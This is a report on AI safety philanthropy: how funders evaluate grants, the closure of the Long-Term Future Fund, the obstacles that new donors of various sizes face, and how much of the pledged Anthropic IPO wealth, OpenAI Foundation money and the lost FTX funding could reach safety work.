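*Review of past grants* (Nicolae, 2024) is less systematic and centres on a $100,000 grant for a video game about the difficulty of switching off an AI. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no sign of the game. The grant's main evaluator agreed that it looked bad in retrospect. He said he probably wouldn't make it again, but added that most early-stage ventures fail and that money was unusually plentiful in 2022.

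The game's effect would have been hard to judge even if it had appeared, as the discussion that followed showed. An earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One commenter said he knew of nobody it had persuaded to work on AI safety. Another knew several people who had learned safety ideas from it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000.

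### What the fund's managers said

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers told donors not to expect GiveWell's rigour. One pointed out that the fund's average grant was about $40,000, while GiveWell's was more than $5 million, so the fund could not spend nearly as much time on each grant. The managers also received private progress reports from grantees every six months, which outsiders could not see. One manager offered to compare these reports with Nicolae's list of apparent failures.

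Private reports can show a reviewer that a grantee did work without publishing it. But grantees write these reports and want more funding, so they have a reason to make their results look good. The fund found the reports useful when a grantee applied again, though someone whose project failed may never reapply. One commenter proposed a short form asking every grantee how far they had met their original aims, with random checks to encourage honest answers.

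By 2024 the fund had commissioned some retrospective evaluation, but it was unhappy with the results. It had also considered paying grantees in stages as they met agreed targets, though one manager thought setting the targets could double the time needed to assess an application. According to Manifund, the fund's last narrative report on its grants covered the period to March 2024. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has promised its first quarterly report by the end of 2026.

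A fund's record may also be of limited use to donors once its managers change. In *Closing the LTFF*, the departing manager writes that the old fund's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, and that a new team shouldn't inherit its reputation along with its name. Donors who spent years learning whether to trust the fund will have to start again.

### Attempts at a GiveWell for AI safety

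Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, evaluates funds for donors. In 2023 it decided to rely on the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. For the Longview fund, it read public statements and some private documents, including the reasoning behind a selection of grants. Such material can show whether grantmakers think carefully, but it reveals much less about what their grants achieved.

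Both funds are closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says the organization approached eight possible replacements in 2026, and only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready to be evaluated. Giving What We Can plans more evaluations in early 2027, and until those are finished it will hold at least part of the donations it receives from October onwards. Small donors who want an independently checked AI safety fund therefore have very few options.

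Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for estimates of the form "$10 million to this group would reduce extinction risk by 0.01–0.1%". He noted that a well-known annual comparison of charities by the writer Larks included no concrete measures of impact and ended in 2021.

*GiveWell for AI Safety* describes an attempt to compare AI safety organisations in about 20 hours. Its author began with more than 50 and separated those that check whether AI systems are safe from those that try to make them safer. She narrowed the list to six nonprofits working on the dangers of superintelligent AI and publicly seeking donations, but couldn't say which was best. Often she could find only a group's own appeal for money and that larger funders hadn't supported it. She asked those funders to publish more of their reasoning, since outsiders can't tell whether a group was rejected or never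 applied.

### Forecasting the effect of a donation

*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* tries to estimate how much difference a donation would make before anyone gives. Its author works for FutureSearch, which sells the forecasting tool. For each of 18 AI safety proposals, the company's AI forecaster estimated the chance of reaching a stated outcome by the end of 2028 with no donation, a partial one or the full amount requested. The outcomes all involved outsiders making a serious commitment, such as signing a public statement or basing official policy on the work. The table gives five examples.

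| Group | Outcome | Full request | No donation | Full donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 non-US G7 parliamentarians back its campaign | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| Apart Research | Two unaffiliated safety groups use its new research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% |
| Forethought | Two official policy documents act on its new research | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% |
| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated safety groups use its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |
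| Tarbell | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supports | $171,000 | 78% | 81% |

Tarbell is the group most likely to succeed, but a donation raises its chances by only three percentage points, partly because other donors may fund it anyway. A donor who looked only at success rates would miss this. Donors can't rank the groups by these gains alone, though, because the outcomes vary in importance and the donations vary in size.

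Funders can eventually see whether the outcomes happen, but not whether the estimated gains were right, because no one can observe the same group both with and without the donation. A funder could test for an average effect by drawing lots among proposals close to its funding bar, then comparing the winners with the losers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 45%, it would need about 160 winners and 160 losers. Few AI safety programmes have that many borderline applicants, though BlueDot, which has made well over a thousand small grants, might.

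### Paying after the work is done

A retroactive prize rewards finished work, so the funder doesn't have to guess whether an applicant will deliver. The Corrigibility Research Fund had paid $75,000 in such prizes by the end of September 2026 and hoped to award over $60,000 more in December. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting independently supervised safety inspections between leading AI companies. Jaan Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million.

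Prizes leave the researcher with the financial risk. Someone who needs $30,000 for a project and has a 30% chance of winning would need a prize of $100,000 to break even on average, and would have to find the $30,000 first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund addresses this by also considering grants for people preparing inspections. Judges still have to decide how much the finished work matters, and if the researcher didn't expect a prize, awarding one can change only what people do next.

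### A lesson from 2024

In its clearest published admission of error, Coefficient Giving said it was slow to expand its technical safety grants. Berger blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with the returns on earlier grants.

The funder had tried to learn from its past grants, but better AI models had made the lesson outdated. This can easily happen in a field that changes within a year or two, because similar work may have become much more or less useful by the time a grant produces results. The admission supports the view that technical research was underfunded in 2024, and it is somewhat credible because it reflects badly on the funder. It is still a judgement, though, and Berger said the results of the expansion remained to be seen.

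### What weak feedback means for the case for more money

When estimates are unreliable, the grants that look best are usually not as good as they look, because luck has helped raise their estimates. In a simple model, a grant that looks *m* times as good as a typical one is really about *mʳ* times as good, where *r* is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences between grants. A grant that looks ten times as good as a typical one is about eight times as good if *r* is 0.9, as it might be with good measurements, and about three times as good if *r* is 0.5.

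Nobody has measured *r* for AI safety. Coefficient Giving says it can offer outside donors grants 2–5 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal ones. If *r* were 0.5, that estimate would shrink to 1.4–2.2 times. The same correction raises the estimates for grants that look worse than usual, so it is a reason to trust rankings less but doesn't imply that AI safety grants are generally bad.

Weak feedback therefore undermines some claims more than others. People can argue that the risk is large, or that few donors are paying to reduce it, without knowing what past grants achieved. But to argue that the next dollar would do more good in AI safety than in malaria control, they also need to estimate how much grants reduce the risk, and that estimate still depends on the judgement of a fairly small group.

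The recent growth in giving makes it harder for donors to learn what their grants achieved. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's total AI grants at $330 million by 2023. Adding its commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 gives about $850 million, less than it expects to commit in 2026 alone. These figures aren't fully comparable, but most of the money is too recent to have produced results that could guide this year's grants.

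Funders could pay for more evaluation. One commenter on Nicolae's review thought 2–8% of a fund's budget would be reasonable. Two percent of Manifund's 2026 estimate for the whole field would be $37 million, which would be worth the money if it made the remaining grants just over 2% better. Evaluators could find out whether a project happened, whether anyone used the results, and how often the grantmaker's predictions came true, though they couldn't measure how much a grant had reduced the risk of catastrophe.

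## What a new funder has to overcome

A donor who wants to fund AI safety has to find projects, judge them and pay for them legally. How hard this is depends largely on how much she has to give. Ana, Ben and Clara are imaginary newcomers in the United States who know nobody in the field. Ana has $100,000 to give once, Ben gives $1 million a year, and Clara has $50 million to spend over five years.

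### Finding projects

Most of the money comes from funders that don't take general applications. According to Manifund, six of the thirteen funders in its table took them on 1 November 2026. Those six expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving runs open calls on particular subjects. The remaining six, which expect to give $710 million, had neither a general application nor an open call. Astralis doesn't take unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic doesn't answer most of the proposals it gets by email.

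This makes things harder for new donors as well as applicants. When groups and funders deal privately, outsiders can't see who is short of money, and groups rarely publish how much more they could use or when their money will run out. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* warns that individual donors mostly hear about groups with good connections and communications staff, which tend to need extra money least. Applicants, meanwhile, have to explain the same plans and budget to each funder separately, often on a different form.

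The grantmaking.ai platform is trying to fix this with a public registry of projects. According to *Find funding fast*, the registry lists each project's current funding needs, track record, and endorsers. Anyone with a Manifund proposal can reuse it. Ana could browse the registry without knowing anyone, though she would rely on groups to keep their entries up to date. The organisers hoped to give away about $1 million a month if their first round went well, but had announced no second round by November.

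By 1 November, Manifund's Trace database, launched in August 2026, covered $3.5 billion in past grants from more than 800 funders. Ben could look up a research group to see who had funded it and how much they gave. But some entries are rough. Trace lists an estimated $47 million in grants from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but itemises only 9% of that. The fund says only that it has raised more than $30 million. Trace also doesn't list rejections.

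Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka runs and describes in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), gives funders the most information. They can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing any money. The platform also imports from other platforms, so some applicants don't have to start again.

Splitting a project's cost in proportion to each funder's money affects small and large donors differently. Suppose the other funders in a round have $45 million, and everyone wants to support the same $100,000 project. If Ana joins with her $100,000, she pays only about $220 of the cost, which leaves nearly all her money for projects that she likes more than the others do. If Clara joins with her $50 million, she pays about $53,000. Much of her money would replace other donors' money, which would then go to projects further down their lists, and that is a good result only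 if she likes those projects too.

### Getting advice

The table lists the main ways a new donor can get help. The regranting figure comes from an earlier appeal in which Manifund recommended its programme to people donating at least $50,000 a year.

| Route | Minimum | What the donor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Longview's advisory service | $1 million a year | A personal giving strategy and recommended grants |
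| Coefficient Giving | $250,000 a year | Recommended grants |
| Longview's private funds | $100,000 | A share in a pooled fund |
| Lightcone Commons | About $50,000 in a round | Applications, evaluations and cost-splitting |
| Manifund regranting | About $50,000 a year | A regrantor to choose projects |
| Transformative AI Fund | None | A share in a pooled fund for early-stage projects |

Some of these limits are loose. Habryka asks only that a funder have a substantial chance of giving $50,000 in the coming round. Mowshowitz says the platform is open to anyone giving away at least $100,000 in the year.

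Advisers have a practical reason to set minimums. An adviser who spends 40 hours on each client directs $2,500 per hour of work for Ana and $25,000 for Ben. Longview closed its public fund, which took gifts of any size, for a similar reason. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, more than 2,000 donors contributed from 2022 onwards, and the fund granted over $3.5 million. But running a public fund well takes sustained attention, and Longview thinks it is better at advising major donors.

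People with less than $50,000 can still give to the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can lists this fund and Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund as options but has evaluated neither. Ana can just about join one of Longview's private funds. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that Longview sends reports on these funds only to their donors, so the funds can support confidential or riskier projects. But outsiders can't check how well the money was spent.

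Ben qualifies for every route in the table, but some people in the field would urge him not to rely too heavily on the usual advisers. They complain that pooled funds and shared advisers lead donors to make similar choices. Suppose three out of ten donors would support a small labour-union campaign on AI if they chose for themselves. If all ten give through one fund whose manager dislikes the campaign, it gets nothing.

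The advisers also overlap, because some people have held roles at several of them. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund, evaluates projects for Lightcone Commons, and previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, and can approve quick grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Ben might spread his money across several of these funds and get less variety than he expected.

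The complaint is less persuasive when a donor has no views yet. Ana may do better by relying on the judgement of someone who has read thousands of applications than by making an uninformed choice herself. Longview's advisory service also designs a separate strategy for each client, so its clients needn't all fund the same things. On Lightcone Commons, funders can choose which evaluators to follow and how much money to give through each, or bring their own.

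### Judging what to fund

Habryka estimates that a funder who already has a trusted evaluator can finish a round in two or three hours. He thinks a funder who needs to choose an evaluator should allow about ten hours to read candidates' work and watch their discussions, and one who wants to pick projects directly needs about fifty.

Choosing projects herself would save Ana about $1,900, because evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct. But the extra forty hours of work would cost her $4,000 if her time is worth $100 an hour. It makes sense only if she enjoys the work, wants to learn, or expects to choose better than the evaluators. The platform charges another 3% either way, though it lowers its fees for very large funders.

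Bringing in a new evaluator makes more sense for Ben than for Ana. Habryka expects evaluators to spend at least 40–50 hours getting started and another 20–30 on each round. A 2% fee on Ana's money would pay a new evaluator around $25–33 an hour for the first round, while the same fee on Ben's would pay $250–333. A percentage fee also gives evaluators a reason to attract money and recommend spending it, even when a donor might do better to wait.

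Clara's difficulty is the number of grants she would have to make. If she spent $10 million a year in grants of $30,000, she would make 333 of them. At ten hours each, they would take about 3,300 hours a year, which is nearly two full-time jobs. Grants of $500,000 would reduce the number to 20. She will therefore be tempted, like other short-staffed funders, to give large sums to established groups.

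Ana's $100,000 is better suited to starting something new. In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to launch Timaeus, a research group. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Timaeus grew and later merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund chose this example for a fundraising appeal, so it shows what a small early grant can lead to, but not how often that happens. Resolution's grant also pays for much more than the work Timaeus was doing.

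Someone making small grants can save time with short applications, but these can put some projects at a disadvantage. *Effective Altruism Grants project update* explains that an early grant programme avoided the multi-page proposals common at foundations because its grants were small and speculative. The organisers acknowledged that projects that were hard to describe briefly suffered as a result, so they asked some applicants for more information.

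A newcomer may also worry about paying for something harmful. Large funders share this worry, partly because one embarrassing grant can damage their other grantees. Ana has no other grantees, so she can take more risks with her reputation, but she has fewer contacts who could warn her about a harmful grant.

Lightcone Commons won't prevent such a grant, because evaluators and funders can criticise a project but can't block another funder from supporting it. Evaluators can also ignore applications outside their expertise, so if a project is missing from all their lists, they may have rejected it or never read it. Ana should ask them before funding anything that could do lasting damage.

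### Paying legally

Suppose Ana wants to support an independent researcher. She can give him money directly, but she won't get a tax deduction. If a deduction would save her 37% in tax, a $100,000 gift to a charity costs her $63,000. For the same cost, she could give the researcher only $63,000. He would have to do about 1.6 times as much good per dollar as the charity for the direct gift to be the better choice.

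She may be able to avoid this by giving through a *fiscal sponsor*, a charity that accepts money for a charitable project and takes legal responsibility for it. Manifund does this for grantmaking.ai. Lightcone Commons has a nonprofit for charitable grants and a company for contracts with other recipients. Habryka can still refuse to process a grant through either, and says sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible.

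Ben could leave much of the paperwork to his adviser. Before a grant payment, Longview Philanthropy examines how the recipient is governed, confirms its legal registration, and asks about upcoming major changes. It then works with the donor's foundation or donor-advised fund to make the payment.

These arrangements help most with ordinary grants to charities. Unusual grants can be difficult even for an experienced fund, and they were one reason the Long-Term Future Fund, which belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's departing lead, Caleb Parikh, writes that many of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals, for-profit companies, or work close to policy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risks for CEA. He found himself considering a narrower range of grants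 to suit CEA's operations.

Parikh thinks CEA's choice was reasonable, but he didn't want to keep working under it. He says the fund also closed because other funders now make many of the small grants it used to make, and because its managers had other work that seemed more useful. The fund was also giving away far less by 2025. The closure is good evidence that legal friction can affect which projects a fund considers, but friction alone probably didn't end the fund.

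About $3.7 million was left. The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, which can arrange grants to individuals, companies and 501(c)(4) groups. The other $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund also belongs to CEA and can still make the unusual grants. CEA is working on better procedures for them.

This matters if Clara considers running her programme inside an existing charity. She would get its accountants and lawyers, but also its caution about anything that could harm its other work. Some new funders avoid the problem by restricting who can receive money. Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. Applicants must be in the United States or Britain, and Mercor pays their institutions rather than the researchers. That simplifies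 the payments but excludes people working alone.

### When the money sits in an account

Ben may want a tax deduction for this year before he has decided what to fund. If he uses a donor-advised fund, nothing obliges him to make any grants afterwards. American donor-advised funds held more than $326 billion in fiscal year 2024. In a typical year, over a third of the accounts make no grants.

Some of those donors are saving for a large gift. But a newcomer who can't find good advice could easily leave the money in the account for years without meaning to, and that delay matters most if transformative AI is close. A donor-advised fund also generally can't pay an individual, so Ben would have to go through a charity to support an independent researcher.

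Clara might set up a private foundation instead. US foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, so hers would have to spend about $2.5 million in the first year. But if it spent only the required minimum, she would fall far short of her plan to spend the money in five years.

Lightcone Commons sets a stricter deadline for funders who join a round. They must send the money within two months of confirming their grants, or Habryka bars them from future rounds. Ben can pay from his donor-advised fund, so he can have a deadline and still keep the early tax deduction.

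### Hiring people or borrowing them

Ana doesn't need staff. If Ben hired a grantmaker for $200,000 a year in salary and other costs, he would have only $800,000 left to give. The grantmaker would have to make those grants 25% better to break even. For Clara, who spends $10 million a year, the same person would have to improve her grants by only about 2%.

Clara can afford to hire, but experienced grantmakers are scarce, and a new funder often recruits them from an existing one. The Transformative AI Fund's head came from Astralis. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety work at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By 1 November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor or announced the results of two calls for research that it had planned to decide by the summer. His departure may not have caused the delay, but Clara could do less good than she expects if her new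 grantmaker leaves a similar gap at another funder.

Clara also has to decide what kind of person to hire. The Long-Term Future Fund relied mostly on people who mainly worked in research, policy or running organisations. Parikh thinks full-time staff are better at handling many small applications, but doubts that full-time grantmaking helps people develop deep views about the field. Clara could employ one person to manage applications and pay several researchers to advise on them part-time.

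On Lightcone Commons, Clara can also give someone a budget for immediate grants. Suppose she gives a researcher a $500,000 budget, and he grants $10,000 to a project. If the project is allocated money in the next round, the first $10,000 goes back into his budget; otherwise, Clara bears the cost. The project gets its money quickly either way, and the round's result gives her some evidence about his judgement.

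A funder can avoid hiring by contributing to a programme that someone else runs. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, for example, is one of the backers of the UK government's Alignment Project. UK AISI handled applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans. A new donor could hardly manage that alone, but contributing would mean accepting the institute's focus on alignment research.

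Outsourcing can also leave a funder dependent on the organisation it chooses. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, several AI companies and philanthropists set up a fund of more than $10 million in October 2023, and the Meridian Institute ran it. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, an industry body whose founding members include OpenAI and Anthropic, had to take over the fund. Manifund reports that the fund has had no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

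### How four funders entered the field

JueYan Zhang entered the field with almost no staff. According to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, he worked in finance for a decade to give money away, then started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in September 2023. An early description put the fund at more than $10 million raised and $7 million paid out. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* now reports more than $30 million raised and over 150 grants, about one a week since the fund began.

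He does this with roughly one full-time worker. His experience as a donor and his contacts let him find projects without an application form, and he makes some of the grants through Manifund, so he doesn't have to handle every payment himself. For donors who trust him, the fund removes most of the barriers that Ana and Ben face. But it has no formal way to accept donations, and outsiders can see few of its grants. The fund would also be hard to continue without him.

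Astralis built a larger organisation, with a British company, a Swedish sister foundation, and a team of 12. More than a dozen donors share the cost, so each pays for less than one employee on average. This gives them a professional team that most couldn't sensibly hire alone.

In its first 18 months, Astralis gave more than $30 million to over 15 grantees, or up to about $2 million each. It concentrated on Europe and Asia, which helped it avoid competing for projects that the large American funders already know. It hopes to grant $100 million in 2027, several times its early pace, which will test whether it can find enough good projects. Its donors have to accept shared decisions, so the complaint about pooled funds applies to Astralis too.

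The German investor Jan Beckers and his sister Lisa founded the GTR Foundation in Berlin in 2023 and supported groups such as Apollo Research for three years before launching a larger fund in September 2026. By then they had contacts and some experience choosing grantees. They take open applications of one to three pages and aim to reply within 21 days.

GTR Foundation's *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million* (2026) explains that the foundation can legally support only non-profit work. But Beckers can also fund companies through Ocean Investment, his family office, which already has a team of 15. A donor without a family office would have to set up a similar organization or fund only non-profits.

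Staffing may be the harder problem for GTR. Its €50 million commitment is about €7–17 million a year. If the average grant were €100,000, the foundation would make 70–170 grants a year. Its website lists four people, including Beckers, his sister and an adviser. It could make fewer, larger grants, but that would leave less room for the individuals and young organisations it wants to support.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund had a slower start. Its founders announced it in 2023 as a spin-off from the Long-Term Future Fund, but its website lists no grants. In 2026 it put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, where it could share applications and evaluators with other funders.

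The Navigation Fund, the foundation of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once said it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund found that this seems not to have happened. That amount would have ranked it fifth among the funders with a 2025 figure in Manifund's table. The plan has disappeared from the foundation's website, and the foundation has given no public reason. It doesn't seem to have lacked money or the ability to make grants, since its giving to all causes grew from $4 million in its first year to more than $60 million by 2025. It may have changed its priorities or failed to find someone to run the programme.

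## Whether the new AI fortunes will reach safety work, and when

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. By then its founders, its staff and the company had promised to give away stock worth more than a hundred times what Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026. Most of that stock has not yet reached a charity, and nobody knows how much of it will go to AI safety.

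### What Anthropic's founders and staff pledged

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. In spring 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, the same pledges were worth about $38 billion.

A month before going public, Anthropic added its own commitment of 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline.

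About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a matching programme. They pledge shares to charities of their choice, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. The company said in its share prospectus that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to meet pledges made before 30 September. The news site TechCrunch used that figure to estimate that the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching could together bring charities $156 billion. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) gives the breakdown, which leaves out the founders' 80%. The table adds the founders' share and shows all the amounts at two share prices.

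| Source | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | $80 billion |
| Employees' pledges | about 240 million | $20 billion | $23 billion |
| Company matching | about 560 million | $46 billion | $53 billion |
| **TechCrunch's total** | **about 1.65 billion** | **$136 billion** | **$156 billion** |
| Founders' 80% | about 1.35 billion | $112 billion | $128 billion |
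| **Everything** | **about 3 billion** | **$248 billion** | **$284 billion** |

Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so even TechCrunch's narrower total is about a quarter of a year's giving.

The Public Benefit Fund makes up half of that total but may do little for AI safety. Anthropic keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. It says the fund might, for example, make large donations to traditional nonprofits, pay specific groups of people, or help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The fund is a limited company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it doesn't have to pay out a minimum amount each year as US private foundations do. It could still pay for outside safety research, and Anthropic has promised details of the fund's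 governance in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

### When the donors can give

Most employees can't hand over much of their stock yet. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, in November, and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. To sell the remaining 55%, they have to make a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60.

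The restrictions cover gifts as well as sales. According to KSL's report, many employees can sell or give away most of their shares from spring 2027. That fits the schedule in the prospectus, which Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* details. Insiders can sell up to about 1.6 billion shares in the first 76 days and up to 4.1 billion more in the ten weeks after the annual results. The largest single release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the next quarter's results or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, so it will come by mid-May 2027 at the latest. These figures include investors' shares as well as employees'.

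The releases could also make the gifts smaller. If many holders sell as soon as they can, the price may fall just as donors become free to give. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed at $88.30 on the second. According to Fortune, they were about 45% above the offer price by 4 December, which is around $120. TechCrunch's $156 billion figure would have been about $145 billion at the second day's close and is nearly $200 billion at $120. At $124.50, the board could also add its first extra 2%, worth about $42 billion, to the fund.

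Donors who don't want to wait for spring can sometimes arrange a swap. Suppose an employee wants to give $100,000 to a safety group now, and a friend plans to give $100,000 to a malaria charity. The friend gives to the safety group instead, and the employee pays the malaria charity once he can sell his shares. Each cause still gets $100,000, and the safety group gets it months earlier. The friend has to trust that the employee will pay even if the shares fall. Some employees could also borrow against their shares, which is riskier for them.

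### From a pledge to a grant

The founders have no legal obligation to keep their pledges. Employees have more reason to keep theirs, because the company matches their donations. If an early employee gives $1 million in stock, the company adds $3 million, so the charity loses $4 million if she never gives.

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thought AI donors might act more quickly than earlier ones, because they expect the technology to bring extreme danger or great benefits soon. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, also expects them to be quick, but he has a business interest in their giving because Daffy provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff. A gift to a donor-advised fund fulfils a pledge, even if the money stays in the fund for years.

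A large gift to a safety organisation can take years to reach projects, so its size can be a poor guide to how much grant money will soon follow. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute coins then worth about $665 million. By Manifund's count, the institute made $7.08 million of grants in 2025, about 1% of that sum. The institute also spends money on its own campaigns, and it may reasonably want the gift to last.

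Other causes are preparing for the same donors. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months working out what would keep it from growing quickly, and has raised investment to supply more mobile phones to people who need them to receive money. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected much more funding for global health later. Animal charities are also talking to employees of AI companies, as Woo describes in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*. At least one co-founder plans to give to a US government savings programme for children.

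AI safety has some advantages in this competition. TechCrunch interviewed employees and institutions and concluded that the money will probably go to AI safety research and organisations associated with effective altruism, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. But effective altruists also fund a lot of global health and animal welfare, so AI safety's share is very uncertain.

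Coefficient Giving's record is a rough guide to how much of their giving Anthropic's staff might direct to AI safety, since the funder draws on similar ideas. It has directed more than $8 billion to all causes since 2014. Its AI grants came to about $850 million by the end of 2025, or roughly a tenth of the total, and that share is rising. Anthropic's staff might give a larger share because they see the technology up close, or a smaller one if they feel their jobs are already their contribution to safety and want their money to do something else.

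### How much AI safety might get

If 5% of the $156 billion reported by TechCrunch goes to AI safety over ten years, the field will get $780 million a year. That would be a large addition, about 42% of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026, but much less than readers might expect from the $156 billion total. The table shows the yearly amount for other shares and periods.

| Share going to AI safety | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
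|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $312 million | $156 million | $78 million |
| 5% | $1.56 billion | $780 million | $390 million |
| 10% | $3.12 billion | $1.56 billion | $780 million |
| 20% | $6.24 billion | $3.12 billion | $1.56 billion |

The highest figure is 80 times the lowest, and all of these combinations are possible. The amount also depends on who gives. If the Public Benefit Fund gives nothing to AI safety, $76 billion remains from the employees' pledges and the matching, and 5% of that spread over ten years is $380 million a year. Adding the founders' shares raises the base to $204 billion and the yearly amount to about $1 billion.

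All of this assumes that the shares hold their value and donors give what they pledged. If the price halved and only two-thirds of the pledged stock reached charities, $780 million a year would become $260 million. Chen asked other grantmakers to consider an 80% fall in the shares' value, which alone would reduce the figure to $156 million. The price could also keep rising, as it did for most of 2026.

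Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe reached a similar conclusion with a wider estimate. In May she calculated that the leading US AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Five percent of that, $1.85 billion, would double the field's expected 2026 funding. Actual grants could be far smaller, because her figure counts what people intend to give.

The yearly averages matter less to people who expect transformative AI soon. If it arrives in three years, a donor spreading $7.8 billion evenly over ten years will have given only $2.3 billion by then. The strongest case for giving early rests on the same worry that transformative AI will arrive before most of the money has been given.

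### The OpenAI Foundation

Grants can be slow to follow even when a nonprofit already owns the shares. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, holds about 26% of OpenAI and has committed $25 billion to its programmes, but has given no timetable. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, Axios, 2026) values the foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies a company worth $500 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion in 2026, which would make the stake worth about $220 billion.

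In June 2026 it was finalising grants worth more than $130 million for what it calls AI resilience, but it had still not listed them by 1 November. Even on the lower valuation of its wealth, $130 billion, those grants come to about 0.1%. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for the whole year would be about 0.2%. A US private foundation with the same wealth would have to pay out about $6.5 billion a year, or 5%.

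This is partly because the foundation has few people to make grants. Manifund found three publicly named members of its AI resilience team, which the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs. In August the foundation described the team as still small. In November the foundation was advertising 15 jobs across all its work, including one for a programme officer on the safety of AI models. People seeking money for AI safety work have no way to approach the foundation.

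Model safety is also only one of the programme's four subjects. If each got a quarter of $250 million, model safety would get about $63 million, or 3% of what Manifund expects the field to receive in 2026. Outside AI resilience, the foundation has programmes for curing diseases and for civil society, and it is developing another on AI's economic effects. Existing universities and hospitals can absorb large sums for medical research, so the foundation's funding for curing diseases may well grow first.

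The OpenAI Foundation could speed up quickly once it has staff, as Coefficient Giving's technical team did in 2025. But a safety group that planned its 2026 budget around the foundation in June would have spent months not knowing whether it was on the list of grantees.

### What happened with FTX money

Many people in the field have seen expected money vanish before. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. It gave budgets to more than a hundred regrantors, and by the end of June it had made about $132 million in grants and investments across several causes, including AI safety.

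In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which could not repay them and filed for bankruptcy. The fund's staff resigned that week. Some grantees never got money the fund had promised, and others faced demands to return what they had received. Effective Ventures, then the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay about $27 million. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

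Besides the lost grants, the collapse left roughly the old amount of money to support more people than before. Some had left well-paid jobs, from which they had been donating, to start AI safety projects. Suppose 100 groups share $100 million, and a new donor brings another $100 million and 100 new groups. If the donor disappears, 200 groups have to share $100 million. Half must close or all must halve their budgets, and a project that would have won a grant before the donor arrived may now be turned away.

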